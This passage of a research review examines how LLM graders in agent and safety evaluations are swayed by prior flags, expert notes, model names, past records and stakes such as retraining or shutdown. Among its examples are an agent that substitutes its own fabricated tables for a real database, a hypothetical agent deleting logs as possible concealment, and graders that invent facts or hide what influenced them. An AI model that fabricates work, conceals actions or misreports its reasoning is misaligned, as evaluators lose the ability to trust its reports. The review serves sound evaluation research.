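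These differences suggest that a typical screening flag would affect a grader less than the expert note did. The flag in the disk-space case comes from a cheaper model, and Sonnet gave an earlier model's verdict less weight than an expert's. But 38% is still a large effect, and nobody has tested how a grader treats a flag that comes with a numerical confidence such as 0.83. These comparisons also used only one grader and had no answer key for the individual errors, so some of the additional errors may have been real.

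The note had roughly half as much effect when it appeared inside the transcript, as part of the agent's conversation, as when it appeared in the grader's system prompt. If an operator mentions a monitor's flag during a run, the grader may give it less weight than it would give the same flag in its instructions, but it probably won't ignore the flag.

Brown and colleagues also retested the pass-or-fail verdicts with a much weaker note, in which an unnamed reader said they had only skimmed the run and thought it might be wrong. Averaged over graders and datasets, the harmful flip rate was 11%, compared with 31% for the expert note. Some of those flips are presumably due to chance, since the majority verdict from three runs can change when repeated without any note. Still, the result suggests that a casual comment in a prompt is worth removing or testing.

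### Failing good work and passing bad work

The expert note reversed a larger share of correct pass verdicts than of correct fail verdicts. The table gives both shares, pooled over the four graders.

| Dataset | Correct pass became a fail | Correct fail became a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Databases | 61% | 34% |
| Web research | 53% | 14% |
| File arrangement | 50% | 18% |
| Terminal tasks | 28% | 5% |
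| Software repair | 21% | 36% |

Software repair is the exception. Brown and colleagues suggest that the graders may have seen this well-known benchmark in training, or that the passing tests in the transcripts made it hard to argue that good work had failed. Without that dataset, all four graders were easier to push towards failure.

If the same asymmetry holds in safety grading, a false alarm from a screen would do more harm than a false all-clear, and graders who see the screen's result would tend to find too much misconduct. This is an extrapolation, because failing to finish a task is different from concealing something. The smaller effect still matters, because a false all-clear that reverses even 5% of correct findings could hide the few runs that the evaluation is meant to catch.

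### How the graders went wrong

Brown and colleagues compared each harmful flip with the same grader's blind run and sorted the flips into three failure modes.

In over-trust, the grader investigates about as well as before and reaches the right conclusion, but changes its verdict to match the note. In one run, an agent had copied 200 customer records into a database. Without a note, the grader confirmed that all 200 were there and passed the run with a confidence of 0.99. With the note, it confirmed the same 200 records and wrote that the evidence strongly indicated success. It then deferred to the expert and failed the run with a confidence of 0.7.

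Hallucination means the grader invents a fact or a requirement to justify the new verdict. In one case, an agent had sorted nine files into folders by size, and the exposed grader confirmed that all nine were in the right place. It then claimed that the agent had worked in the wrong directory, although its own check showed that the agent's directory was the one under evaluation.

A grader under-investigates when it searches less thoroughly and stops at the first sign that the note is right. One agent was supposed to analyse a database of about 300,000 employees but made up its own tables with 12 rows. Without a note, the grader queried the real tables, discovered the substitution and rated the work 25% complete. After a note that the work was finished, the grader never queried the real tables and rated the work 95% complete. It noticed that the agent seemed to have created its own data but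 treated this as a minor concern.

A panel of three models classified the flips and attributed 75% of Opus 4.7's and 67% of Sonnet 4.6's to over-trust. The other two graders' flips had a more even mixture of causes. To check the panel, three people independently labelled 97 flips on the pass-or-fail verdict, without seeing the panel's labels. Their majority labels were 73% over-trust, 18% under-investigation and 9% hallucination, meaning invented evidence. The panel found hallucination in 26 of the 97 flips, compared with 9 for the people, so its hallucination figures are probably too high.

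Over-trust is easy to spot when the grader's reasoning contradicts its verdict, as it did with the 200 records, but some cases in the same category are much less obvious. In one, an agent had to list musical instruments in a museum's collection and called one of them a huqin. The museum calls it an erhu, which is a type of huqin. The grader learned this both with and without the note, but it accepted the answer in two of its three blind runs and rejected it in all three exposed runs. A person who read only an exposed verdict would see a strict but sensible argument and could not tell, without the blind runs, that the note may have affected the verdict.

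The same problem can arise with the deleted log directory. A grader that has seen the flag could argue persuasively that the deletion was concealment without inventing anything, so checking its reasoning for mistakes wouldn't show whether the flag had determined the verdict.

### Reference scores and other agents' answers

Seeing another answer's score can also change the score a grader gives. In *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Dou and colleagues (2025) gave five graders a sample answer to the same question and the score it deserved. When that score was between 1 and 4, three of the graders tended to give a similar score to the answer they were grading.

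When the prompt included a sample that deserved full marks, between 35% and 49% of the scores differed from those given without a sample. The scores given with this sample agreed with human ratings at least as well as those given with lower-scoring samples or none. A good sample gives the grader relevant information as well as a number, because it shows what a good answer contains. The share of scores that change is therefore a poor measure of harm unless there is an independent standard for the right score.

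Graders can also respond to the same information in opposite ways. Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026), in *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, had six graders rate the same answers with and without statements that other agents had supposedly made about the question. On a test of common misconceptions, Mistral 7B gave higher ratings when those agents were all right and lower ratings when they were all wrong. Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-4o and GPT-5.4-mini did the reverse, and Qwen2.5 7B's ratings changed little. Guerra and colleagues recommend reporting each grader's results separately, because an average could hide substantial effects on individual graders.

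### Tests on safety transcripts

None of these experiments showed a safety grader a real flag that a screen had produced for an AI system's transcript. *Jagged Judges* (2026) is closer in subject. Its graders classify the last response in an adversarial conversation as safe or unsafe, and a challenger then tells them that an experienced moderator, or three independent reviewers, reached the opposite verdict. But these claims are scripted, and the study tests whether graders keep their first verdict under pressure. In a pipeline, a grader sees the flag before it forms a verdict.

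Safety graders might be harder to sway than the graders in the two main studies, because the ones Alloula and colleagues tested seldom departed from their existing assumptions. A flag might therefore have little effect on the verdict when a grader already considers the conduct clearly safe or clearly unsafe. It might have more effect in a case like the deleted logs, where the grader has no strong assumption, but nobody has tested that directly.

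Safety pipelines do make room for such information. The final grading prompt in *JEV as a Judge for Agent Trace Security* (2026) includes a place for an evidence log from an earlier triage stage. In the printed version, the log is empty, and the prompt warns that an empty log is not proof of safety and that the grader must verify the complete trace itself. The warning covers cases where a grader learns that an earlier screen of the run found nothing, a kind of exposure that neither of the main studies measured.

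## How the model's name, its record and the stakes change a verdict

The target's name, its past conduct and the consequences of a low score can change a verdict, even though none of them describes what the target did this time. They are less directly related to the case than an earlier flag or score, which is at least an opinion about it. The evidence on names comes mostly from graders that judged essays, stories and arguments. In the main experiment on stakes, graders judged whether responses were safe.

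### Who the grader thinks wrote it

In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) had four models write 4,800 short statements on 24 contested topics, such as pandemic lockdowns and Taiwan's sovereignty. Each model then rated its agreement with every statement from 0% to 100% under ten conditions, giving 192,000 ratings in total. One condition was blind. The others attributed the statement to a person of unstated nationality, a person from France, China or the USA, an unnamed language model, or one of the four models by name.

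Blind ratings averaged above 90% whichever model had written the statements. The label "LLM" changed each grader's average by less than one point; Mistral's fell by 0.85 and o3-mini's rose by 0.60. The label "a person from China" lowered DeepSeek Reasoner's ratings by 6.18 points overall and by 24.43 points on international politics, where o3-mini's fell by only 2.64. An evaluator who tested only one grader on one topic could therefore find almost no effect of attribution or a very large one.

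Germani and Spitale suggest that the graders compared each statement with what they expected its author to believe. DeepSeek Reasoner gave a statement supporting Taiwan's independence 85% when the author was described as "a person" and 0% when the author was described as "a person from China", because it expected a Chinese author to support Beijing's position. A similar expectation could make a safety verdict more lenient or more severe. A grader that expects a certain model to be careful might treat the deleted log directory as routine maintenance, or might find the deletion more suspicious because it is out of character.

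A label can also reverse a grader's preference between two texts. In *The Human-Authorship Halo*, Haverals and Martin (2026) used a book in which the French writer Raymond Queneau retells one trivial incident on a bus in 99 styles. Fourteen models each rewrote the story in 30 of those styles. The same models then judged whether the AI version or the English translation of Queneau's matched the style better.

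| Labels on the two texts | AI version chosen |
|---|---|
| None | 54.5% |
| Correct | 39.9% |
| Swapped, so that the AI version appears to be human | 65.7% |

The AI versions narrowly won when the graders didn't know who had written what, and clearly lost when they did. Haverals and Martin report a bias of 25.8 points, which is the gap between the two labelled conditions. Compared with blind grading, the labels produced a fall of 14.6 points in one condition and a rise of 11.2 in the other.

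People also preferred text labelled as human, but less strongly than the models did. In a first experiment, which compared only Queneau with GPT-4, the gap between the labelled conditions was 13.7 points for 556 people and 34.3 points for 13 models. The plain labels "AI-authored" and "Human-authored" produced a gap of similar size in the models, so Queneau's fame doesn't explain their preference.

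The graders might have relied on the label because literary style is a matter of taste, but one exercise had a rule that anyone could check. It required a lipogram without the letter *e*, and GPT-4's version contained nine. The models chose that version in 11 of 38 judgments when it was labeled correctly and in 23 of 36 when it was labeled as written by a human. People moved the other way, from 12 of 31 to 6 of 33. These numbers are small, but they give some reason to doubt that a clear rule protects a grader from a label. Brown and colleagues' study gives a similar reason, because its tool-using graders confirmed the facts and still reversed their verdicts.

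The human-or-AI label matters less in most safety evaluations, because the grader knows that every target is an AI. It could distort an evaluation that compares a model's behavior with a human baseline, or one that includes human-written transcripts as controls. Most evaluators have more reason to worry about the names of particular models, including the grader's own.

### The grader's own work and other models' names

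A developer may use one of its models to grade another, so a grader could learn that the target is a closely related model or even the same one. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) separated the effect of being told this from the effect of the text itself. A model's writing has a recognisable style and may also be better than other models' writing, so a grader that scores its own text higher isn't necessarily biased.

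To remove the influence of writing style, Chae and colleagues had ten models select story elements instead of writing anything. Each model chose 20 elements from a fixed list of 200 one-sentence descriptions, and repeated this 30 times. The same ten models then scored all 300 selections from 1 to 7 on originality, coherence and two other qualities, without knowing which model had made them. Chae and colleagues found no preference for a grader's own selections in the average score, after allowing for the fact that some models' selections scored well with nearly every grader and some graders were more generous than others. This analysis left out two graders that gave almost everything the same few scores. Before these adjustments, seven of the ten models gave their own selections higher average scores than other models' selections.

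They then tested the effect of labels. For each grader, they found 40 pairs of selections with nearly equal blind scores, one made by the grader and one by another model. The grader scored every selection twice, once labeled "your own selection" and once labeled as another language model's. The own-work label raised the average score by 0.43 points relative to the other label. The selection's true source had no significant effect.

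All ten graders scored selections labelled as their own higher than those labelled as another model's, but the labels changed the graders' scores in different ways relative to their blind scores.

| Grader | "Own" label compared with blind | "Other" label compared with blind |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.30 | −0.34 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +0.28 | −0.02 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.02 | −0.34 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −0.19 | −0.38 |

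Five other graders resembled Gemini, raising the score under one label and lowering it under the other. GPT-5.5 became harsher when a selection was attributed to another model, so only keeping it from grading its own work would leave the effect in place. Without a blind baseline, an evaluator would see similar gaps between the two labels for Claude and GPT-5.5 and miss that Claude had become more generous and GPT-5.5 harsher.

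The direction of the label's effect can also depend on what the grader is scoring. In a smaller repeat with 90 research proposals, scored from 1 to 10, the own-work label raised the overall score by 0.20 but lowered the feasibility score by 0.12. These results don't show that a grader would be lenient about its own misconduct. It might apply a stricter standard of feasibility to proposals labeled as its own, and it might do the same for safety.

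Chae and colleagues deliberately left out real model names, which have reputations attached. Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues (2025) used real names in *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations*. ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 each wrote a blog post for ten titles, then picked the best post for each title when the posts were labelled with no names, the correct names or one of two sets of false names.

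Posts generally did better under the name "Claude" and worse under "Gemini", even when Gemini was the grader. Gemini chose its own posts 45.3% of the time without names, 11.3% with correct names, and 51.4% when the same posts carried the name "Claude". Claude chose its own posts 46.7% of the time without names and 18.5% when they carried the name "Gemini". The name on a post can evidently affect a grader's choice more than any preference for its own work.

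The exact percentages are only rough estimates because the test used just ten posts from each model. Making graders pick a single winner also exaggerates the effect, because a post can lose votes when its rival gets a more attractive name. When the same graders scored each post separately for coherence, informativeness and conciseness, the labels moved scores by at most 12 points out of 100. Safety graders usually score one transcript at a time, so this smaller effect is the better guide to how labels would influence them. A shift of that size could still change which model looks safer in a close comparison.

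### What the producer did before

None of these experiments told the grader how the producer had behaved on earlier tasks. The model names used by Saraf and colleagues come closest, since a grader may associate a name with what its training data said about that model. But with only a name, the grader has to infer the model's reputation, whereas a line such as "this model hid its actions in 4 of its last 50 runs" would state it directly. A very new model may also have a long record in the evaluator's database but no reputation in the grader's training data. The label studies therefore can't show how much a bad record would raise the rate of misconduct findings, or whether a clean record would lower it.

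Unlike the name of an author, a record of concealment has an obvious bearing on whether the model concealed something again, so a change in the verdict isn't automatically an error. Bayes' rule gives a rough idea of how much change the record could justify:

odds of concealment after reading the transcript = odds before reading it × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the transcript is if the agent was concealing something than if it was not. Suppose that models in general conceal their actions in 2% of such runs, while this one has done so in 4 of 50 (8%). If the transcript of the deleted logs has a likelihood ratio of 4, the probability of concealment is about 8% for a typical model and 26% for this one. This model's record more than triples the probability, but "no concealment" is still the better verdict in both cases.

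For a grader that reports whichever conclusion is more probable, the record should change the verdict only when the likelihood ratio lies between 11.5 and 49. Concealment is improbable even for this model if the evidence is weaker than that, and probable for any model if it is stronger. An evaluator could test a grader against this range by giving it the same transcripts with no record, a bad record and a clean one. If the grader found concealment in runs with little evidence of it only when shown the bad record, it would be giving the record too much weight. The calculation assumes that the earlier findings were correct and that the earlier runs resembled this one, and a single line in a prompt rarely establishes either.

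### What the verdict will cause

Telling the grader about the consequences of its verdict, such as retraining after a low score, gives it no evidence about whether a response is harmful. Any effect on the verdict is therefore a grading error, even if it happens to correct another error. This makes Gupta and colleagues' experiment easier to interpret than the studies of names.

The 1,520 responses included safe answers, refusals, plainly harmful answers and borderline ones that presented something dangerous as general knowledge and left out the warnings. Most answered prompts from HarmBench or WildGuard, a collection of adversarial prompts and responses that shares its name with the safety judge. The rest answered questions from MT-Bench, a general set used to compare chatbots. The three graders labelled each response safe or unsafe, both with the neutral prompt and with the sentences about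 retraining, shutdown and release.

Gupta and colleagues predicted that the two threats to the target would make graders more lenient and that the prospect of wide release would make them stricter. Instead, all three sentences made them slightly more lenient on average. Across HarmBench and WildGuard, the share of unsafe verdicts fell by 2.2 to 3.5 percentage points, depending on the grader and the sentence.

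The paper's headline result is much larger. DeepSeek-R1-32B, a reasoning model, labeled 33.1% of the borderline HarmBench answers unsafe under the neutral prompt and 23.3% when told that high scores would lead to release. The difference is about 15 verdicts out of 150. This grader ran at a temperature of 0.6, so some verdicts would have changed between two runs of the same prompt. The threat of shutdown, supposedly the most serious consequence, lowered the unsafe rate on the same answers by only 2.3 percentage points.

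It is also the largest fall among 72 combinations of grader, dataset, type of response and sentence, and the largest of many noisy results usually overstates the true effect. Gupta and colleagues found the five largest changes significant in paired tests, but selecting the largest changes for testing makes significant results more likely.

As broader evidence, the paper reports that 58 of the 72 combinations showed a change at or below zero, which counts no change as leniency. In the paper's detailed results, unsafe verdicts became less common in 46 combinations, stayed the same in 10 and became more common in 16, so the total at or below zero is 56, not 58. Six of the ten unchanged combinations involve Qwen2.5-72B grading refusals, and it could not have become more lenient about these because it had called none of them unsafe to begin with.

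The 46 decreases still outnumber the 16 increases by a wide margin, but they come mainly from one dataset.

| Grader | HarmBench: fewer / same / more unsafe verdicts | WildGuard: fewer / same / more unsafe verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 9 / 3 / 0 | 1 / 6 / 5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 11 / 0 / 1 | 5 / 0 / 7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 10 / 0 / 2 | 10 / 1 / 1 |
| All three | 30 / 3 / 3 | 16 / 7 / 13 |

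On WildGuard, two of the three graders became stricter more often than more lenient. The 72 results also aren't independent, because all three sentences are compared with the same neutral run. If that run had a few extra unsafe verdicts by chance, every sentence would seem to cause leniency. Gupta and colleagues applied a significance test to the count that assumes independence, so it makes the pattern look more certain than it is.

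The MT-Bench results, which the 72 combinations leave out, are mixed. DeepSeek-V3's unsafe verdicts on flawed answers fell by 12.5 points under the release sentence, more than the headline fall, though on only 80 answers. Its unsafe verdicts on refusals rose by 11.3 points under the threat of shutdown. "Unsafe" is hard to interpret for an ordinary question about writing or mathematics, so these shifts may reflect confusion about the label.

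The experiment also doesn't control for the effect of adding text to the prompt. The neutral system prompt is only "You are a helpful AI assistant." Each of the others adds a paragraph that begins "IMPORTANT CONTEXT" and describes the purpose of the evaluation. A paragraph of the same length about where the results would be stored might have had the same effect. This is more plausible because opposite incentives moved verdicts in the same direction, contrary to the prediction. Gupta and colleagues suggest that training has made models avoid conflict whenever the stakes seem high. That is possible, but they didn't test whether any added paragraph would have the same effect.

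Both explanations support leaving the sentence out. A fall of three points matters little if an evaluation is looking for large differences, but it can matter when a model is close to a threshold. The most worrying result is the effect on plainly harmful answers. Qwen2.5-72B caught 96% of the 150 such answers from HarmBench under the neutral prompt and 92% with either the shutdown or the release sentence, so it missed six more. Its false alarm rate on safe answers improved, falling from 10% to 7.3%. The average shift combines this improvement with the increase in missed harmful answers.

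### What the grader's explanation leaves out

Even when a name or a consequence has influenced a verdict, the grader's explanation usually shows no sign of it, so reading explanations is a poor substitute for running every case twice. In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) gave GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash pairs of answers to everyday questions and pairs of short stories, with a line under each pair saying who had written the two texts or when. GPT-4o chose the first answer 62% of the time when the labels attributed it to an expert and the second to an unknown source, and 44% of the time when the labels were swapped. No explanation in the study mentioned a label.

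Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, extended the test to six graders and more kinds of label. Swapping the "human" and "LLM" labels on the stories changed how often a grader chose the first story by 7 to 45 percentage points. No grader mentioned the source in more than 1.5% of its explanations.

The models did mention other labels. On factual questions, Qwen3-235B mentioned the author's education in 76% of its explanations and Gemma 3 27B in 58%. They also mentioned the author's race in 46% and 25%, although swapping the race labels changed Qwen's choices by only three points and Gemma's not at all. The presence or absence of a label in an explanation therefore doesn't prove whether the label affected the verdict.

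In both studies, the grader gave its choice first and a brief reason afterwards. A reason written after the choice can't have produced it, and one sentence leaves little room to mention anything except the quality of the text. DeepSeek-R1-32B writes out its reasoning before it answers, so Gupta and colleagues could search that reasoning for signs of influence. They looked for words and phrases about retraining, shutdown, release, consequences in general and strategic caution. They report no matches in 4,560 judgments, although their results for this grader cover only about 3,460.

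A result of exactly zero is surprising because the search terms included "production", "consequence" and "permanently", which should occasionally appear in thousands of discussions of harmful requests, even when the stakes are not discussed. The search may have failed, or it may not have covered all the reasoning. Running it on a few passages known to contain the terms would show whether it worked.

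Even a working search would miss a paraphrase such as "the developers might take this model offline". It would also miss any influence that the grader never puts into words, the possibility that concerns Gupta and colleagues most. A low rate of mentions across all verdicts can also mislead, because most verdicts don't change. In the headline result, the net change was about 15 verdicts in 150, so much of the reasoning may have had no influence to report. Comparing the reasoning behind the verdicts that changed with the reasoning behind those that stayed the same would be more informative.

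Some graders do acknowledge the influence. DeepSeek Reasoner cited the author's nationality to explain its 0% rating of the statement on Taiwan. It may have treated nationality as a legitimate reason, whereas a grader judging quality or safety has no obvious way to use the author's name in its argument. If so, explanations would be least informative about the facts that an evaluator considers irrelevant.

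Haverals and Martin compared 5,846 pairs of explanations in which the same model judged the same two texts, once with correct "human" and "AI" labels and once with the labels swapped. The model changed its choice in 32.5% of the pairs. The size of the average shift implies that the choice followed the "human" label in roughly 29% of all pairs and the "AI" label in roughly 3%. In 96% of the pairs in which the choice changed, the model used at least one criterion, such as vocabulary or adherence to the style's rules, to favour one text the first time and the other text the second time. This happened in only about 1% of the pairs in which the choice stayed the same.

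In the exercise that imitated a Cockney accent, the models chose GPT-4's version in 9 of 39 judgments when the labels were correct and in 35 of 39 when they were swapped. One model, shown the correct labels, praised the heavy phonetic spelling in Queneau's translated version as a "deep commitment" to the accent, while another, shown the swapped labels, called the same text "nearly incomprehensible". Each comment describes a real feature of the text without mentioning who wrote it.

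## Whether telling a grader to ignore information works

A grader's explanation usually doesn't show whether it followed an instruction to ignore a flag. To find out, the evaluator has to repeat the comparison of exposed and blind verdicts with the instruction in the prompt. Researchers who have done this report results ranging from no improvement to an almost complete return to blind verdicts. The results vary partly because the graders and tasks differ, and partly because researchers disagree about what counts as an instruction working.

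### Four ways an instruction can work

Suppose the prompt for the disk-space case contains both the screen's flag and a sentence telling the grader to ignore it. An evaluator could judge the sentence by any of four standards:

- No average shift: over many runs, the grader finds concealment as often with the flags as without them.
- No dependence on the value shown: the grader finds concealment as often when the flag says "concealment" as when it says "no concealment".
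- The same verdict case by case: each run gets the verdict it would have got blind, apart from chance variation.
- No loss of accuracy: as many verdicts are correct with the flags as without them.

An instruction that meets the third standard regardless of what the flags contain also meets the other three. The reverse isn't true, because harmful and helpful flips can cancel out and leave accuracy unchanged. A grader that becomes more suspicious after seeing any earlier result, good or bad, meets the second standard but fails the first.

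A grader that serves as an independent check on the screen has to meet the third standard. If only the accuracy of the verdict matters, the fourth is enough. A grader could meet the fourth without ignoring anything, by following good flags and resisting bad ones.

### A warning that seems to halve the bias

Kapetanovic and colleagues tested a warning on one summarisation task, with GPT-4.1 as the grader. They told it to score the answer only by the rubric and to disregard earlier scores, attempt numbers and revision metadata. In another prompt, they didn't mention the metadata but asked for a step-by-step analysis, with evidence for each criterion, and a score based only on that analysis. Under each prompt, GPT-4.1 scored the same answer 100 times without metadata and 100 times with each of four earlier scores, from 1.0 to 3.9.

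| Added to the prompt | Mean score without metadata | Mean score with metadata | Difference (95% interval) | Change in score per extra point in the earlier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.245 | 3.817 | −0.429 (−0.462 to −0.395) | +0.267 |
| Warning | 4.500 | 4.043 | −0.457 (−0.479 to −0.435) | −0.007 |
| Step-by-step analysis | 4.458 | 3.825 | −0.633 (−0.703 to −0.565) | +0.506 |

The difference in the warning's row is the residual effect, because both prompts contain the warning:

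4.043 − 4.500 = −0.457

Without the warning, the exposure effect was −0.429. The two intervals overlap, so the warning didn't clearly make the shift worse, but it failed by the first standard because it didn't meaningfully reduce the shift either.

An evaluator who skipped the blind runs with the warning would have compared 4.043 with the only blind score available, 4.245. The gap is then −0.202, and the warning seems to have removed more than half of the bias. In fact, it had raised scores in general. It lifted the average by 0.255 even when the prompt contained no metadata to disregard, and this rise hides part of the fall:

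−0.202 = −0.457 + 0.255

The smaller figure applies if the evaluator adds the warning only to revised answers. First attempts will then average 4.245 and revisions 4.043, so the gap between them will shrink. But it shrinks because one error offsets another, and the warning may not raise scores by the same amount on a different task.

By the second standard, the warning worked almost perfectly, since the new score no longer depended on the earlier one. Without the warning, an earlier score of 1.0 lowered the new score by about 0.8 points and one of 3.9 barely changed it, but with the warning, every earlier score lowered the new one by about 0.46. The warning therefore helped answers that had done very badly before and hurt those that had nearly passed. An evaluator who only compared the effects of two different earlier scores, with no blind run, would have found no difference and missed the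 shift.

The step-by-step prompt increased the average shift by almost half and nearly doubled the dependence on the earlier score. It also used 18% more tokens than the original prompt, while the warning used 6% more. All of these figures come from one grader and one text, and the intervals cover only the variation between repeated calls. The figures are therefore more useful as an example of how to calculate a residual effect than as evidence of its usual size.

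### The same warning on labels with known answers

The warning worked much better on the 441 messages from the compliance system, for which Kapetanovic and colleagues had human labels to compare with GPT-4.1's. The table covers the 219 messages that the earlier classifier had labelled correctly but for which the researchers showed GPT-4.1 a randomly chosen wrong label.

| Added to the prompt | Accuracy without the label | Accuracy with the wrong label | Correct verdicts that changed to the wrong label |
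|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 76.26% | 68.49% | 17 of 167 (10.18%) |
| Warning | 74.43% | 74.43% | 7 of 163 (4.29%) |
| Step-by-step analysis | 68.04% | 62.56% | 20 of 149 (13.42%) |

With the warning, the wrong labels caused no net loss of accuracy. The 95% interval runs from a loss of 5.0 points to a gain of 4.6, so a modest loss is still possible. The improvement over the unwarned grader is statistically significant. The warning appears to meet the fourth standard here, though the evidence is limited to 219 cases.

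It doesn't quite meet the third, because seven correct verdicts changed to match the wrong label in the prompt. GPT-4.1 was right about 163 messages with the label and 163 without it, so at least seven other verdicts must have changed from wrong to right. Some of these changes may be due to chance, which could affect a few verdicts even at a temperature of zero.

The warning worked less well on the 222 messages that the earlier classifier had labelled wrongly. The classifier's label cut GPT-4.1's corrections from 48 to 25 without the warning and from 66 to 50 with it. A mismatched baseline would be especially misleading here, because the warned grader with the label made about as many corrections (50) as the unwarned grader without it (48), which would suggest that the warning had eliminated the label's effect.

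Combining the two groups gives a fairer summary. Wrong labels reduced the number of correct verdicts by 40 without the warning (from 215 to 175) and by 16 with it (from 229 to 213), so the warning removed about 60% of the damage. The remaining damage came from the classifier's real mistakes. These may be harder to disregard than random wrong labels because they are more plausible, although the two groups also contained different messages. Wrong flags in a safety pipeline are more like the classifier's mistakes, because a screen's errors are rarely random.

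### A guard against a false expert

Brown and colleagues tested four ways to counter the effect of their note from a supposed expert, using Sonnet 4.6 as the grader on all five datasets. One was a guard, a line in the system prompt warning that any earlier review or stated outcome might be unreliable or adversarial. It told the grader to reach its own conclusion from the evidence and not to defer.

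The other remedies were meant to improve the investigation. A checklist required the grader to work out the requirements and cite something it had observed for each one. A short guide, which the researchers distilled from the grader's past runs, contained instructions to verify claims and take requirements literally. A second pass without tools reviewed each "fail" verdict and overturned any that didn't cite a specific failure.

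| Remedy | Harmful flips | Helpful flips |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 30% |
| Guard | 5% | 12% |
| Checklist | 16% | 19% |
| Guide from past runs | 8% | 13% |
| Second pass | 16% | 29% |

The harmful rate is calculated among verdicts that were correct without the note, and the helpful rate among those that were wrong. The guard was the simplest remedy and prevented more harmful flips than any other remedy, but it also prevented more than half of the helpful ones.

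Sonnet's blind accuracy in the main experiment was about 75%, so these rates imply an accuracy of about 69% with the note alone and 74% with the note and the guard. The guard would almost meet the fourth standard, though about 7 verdicts in 100 would still differ from the blind ones.

In this experiment, the note always contradicted the blind verdict. A real flag sometimes agrees with it, and when the two disagree, the flag is sometimes right. For every 100 disagreements in which the flag is wrong, the guard saves 13 correct verdicts (18 − 5). For every 100 in which the flag is right, it loses 18 corrections (30 − 12). The two effects balance when the flag is right in 13 / (13 + 18), or 42%, of disagreements. Above that rate, the guard will lower accuracy, assuming that a screen's flag affects the grader as the expert note did.

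Brown and colleagues call the reductions from the guard and the guide an "optimistic bound", because they wrote both knowing that the misleading information would be a verdict attributed to an authority. An evaluator who doesn't know what will mislead the grader can't tailor either one that way. The target's name, for example, is neither a review nor a stated outcome, so the guard doesn't clearly cover it.

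### Less biased on average but further from the blind answer

Christian and Mazor judged instructions mainly by the third standard. Instead of counting yes and no answers, they measured how strongly a model leaned towards one or the other, in logits:

response = ln(probability of "yes" / probability of "no")

A response of 0 means the two answers are equally likely, and +1 means "yes" is about 2.7 times as likely as "no". A difference of 3.85 logits multiplies the odds by 47, enough to take a model from 50% "yes" to 98%.

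The next table shows the average size of the difference between the response to a scenario that included race and gender and the response to the same scenario without them. Each difference is counted as positive, so shifts towards "yes" and "no" can't cancel out.

| Instruction | GPT-4.1 | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.85 | 1.34 |
| Do not discriminate | 4.85 | 2.48 |
| Ignore race and gender | 4.64 | 2.49 |
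| Answer as if you did not know them | 9.24 | 5.46 |
| Answer from a version without them | 7.25 | 3.81 |

The first three instructions partly reduced the differences between demographic groups, but both models still favoured Black people under all three, and Qwen still favoured women. The instructions also moved individual responses further from the blind ones. Asking a model to imagine that it did not know the information moved them furthest.

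For the last row, the researchers put a version of the scenario without race or gender into the conversation, as though the model had written it. They then told the model to imagine it had never seen the original and to consider only the new version. Race and gender no longer had a significant effect on either model's responses. But the responses were still far from the blind ones, with GPT-4.1 leaning more towards "yes" and Qwen more towards "no". The warning about earlier scores produced the same pattern, in which the answer stopped depending on the particular value in the prompt but didn't return to what it would have been if the prompt had contained no value.

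These numbers may look worse than they are in practice, for two reasons. First, a change of several logits doesn't always alter the answer, and a model that moves from 9.2 to 5.4 is still more than 99% sure of "yes". Second, the blind responses seem to come from prompts without the instruction, so the distances combine the residual effect with any effect of the instruction itself. The instruction's own effect may be large, since telling both models to ignore race and gender left them more inclined to say "yes" than they were when blind. Comparing demographic groups avoids this second problem because every group's prompt contained the same instruction.

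### Correcting too far

An instruction to avoid a bias indicates which way to adjust the answer but not by how much. In a scenario about a scholarship, GPT-4.1 favoured male applicants of all four races by an average of 0.67 logits. When Christian and Mazor asked it to answer as if it didn't know the applicant's race or gender, it disfavoured male applicants by 1.95 logits. Qwen slightly favoured women in the same scenario, but disfavoured them by 1.19 logits when told not to discriminate.

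Their experiment on sycophancy, the tendency to side with the user, shows the same thing on a larger scale. They wrote 60 disputes, such as a quarrel between flatmates over washing up, and gave the model both sides' accounts in full. They varied only the order of the accounts and which one was labelled as the user's. GPT-4.1 favoured the user's side by an average of 9.34 logits. When told not to be sycophantic, it favoured the other side by 5.94 logits. Instructions to ignore which side was the user's, or to answer as if it didn't know, left a bias of between 2.5 and 6.6 logits in the user's favour. Qwen's bias towards the user was 16.10 logits without these instructions and stayed above 11 with each of them.

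Adjusting the wording until the average reaches zero wouldn't be enough to solve this. GPT-4.1 sided against the user in a minority of disputes even without an instruction, so biases in opposite directions could cancel out in the average.

A safety grader that overcorrected in this way would be more lenient towards runs a screen had flagged. Nobody has shown this happening with safety transcripts, but it would be a serious mistake, because a reasonably accurate screen flags the runs most likely to contain misconduct. An evaluator can check for it by testing whether the instruction makes exposed verdicts less severe than blind ones.

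### Instructions to check instead of ignore

Some side information contains specific claims that the grader can check against the material it is grading. Liu and Gao (2026) studied this in *Trusting the Tool*, using models that audited code for security flaws. Each audit included notes from a static analyser, a program that examines code without running it. Some notes gave false assurances, for example that an earlier line checked a value before the program used it, when the function contained no such check. Others were false alarms about missing checks that were in fact present.

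False assurances did more damage than false alarms. The model deepseek-chat caught 75% of flawed functions when given true notes, but only 64% when given false assurances about the same operations. False alarms never significantly reduced accuracy, and often improved it, because the model looked for the check and found it. In Brown and colleagues' study, by contrast, graders were mostly easier to push towards a failing verdict. This may be because the expert's note there gave only a verdict and didn't mention a missing check that the grader could look for. Evaluators therefore can't assume that a screen's false alarms will always do more harm than its false all-clears.

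Liu and Gao tried eight ways of presenting the notes. On the first set of functions, the best instruction described the assurances as claims to verify and raised accuracy under false assurances by 18 percentage points. The improvement did not replicate on functions they had held back. Chance may have inflated the first gain, since it was the largest of several. The held-back functions also included longer code and other kinds of flaw, which might explain some of the difference.

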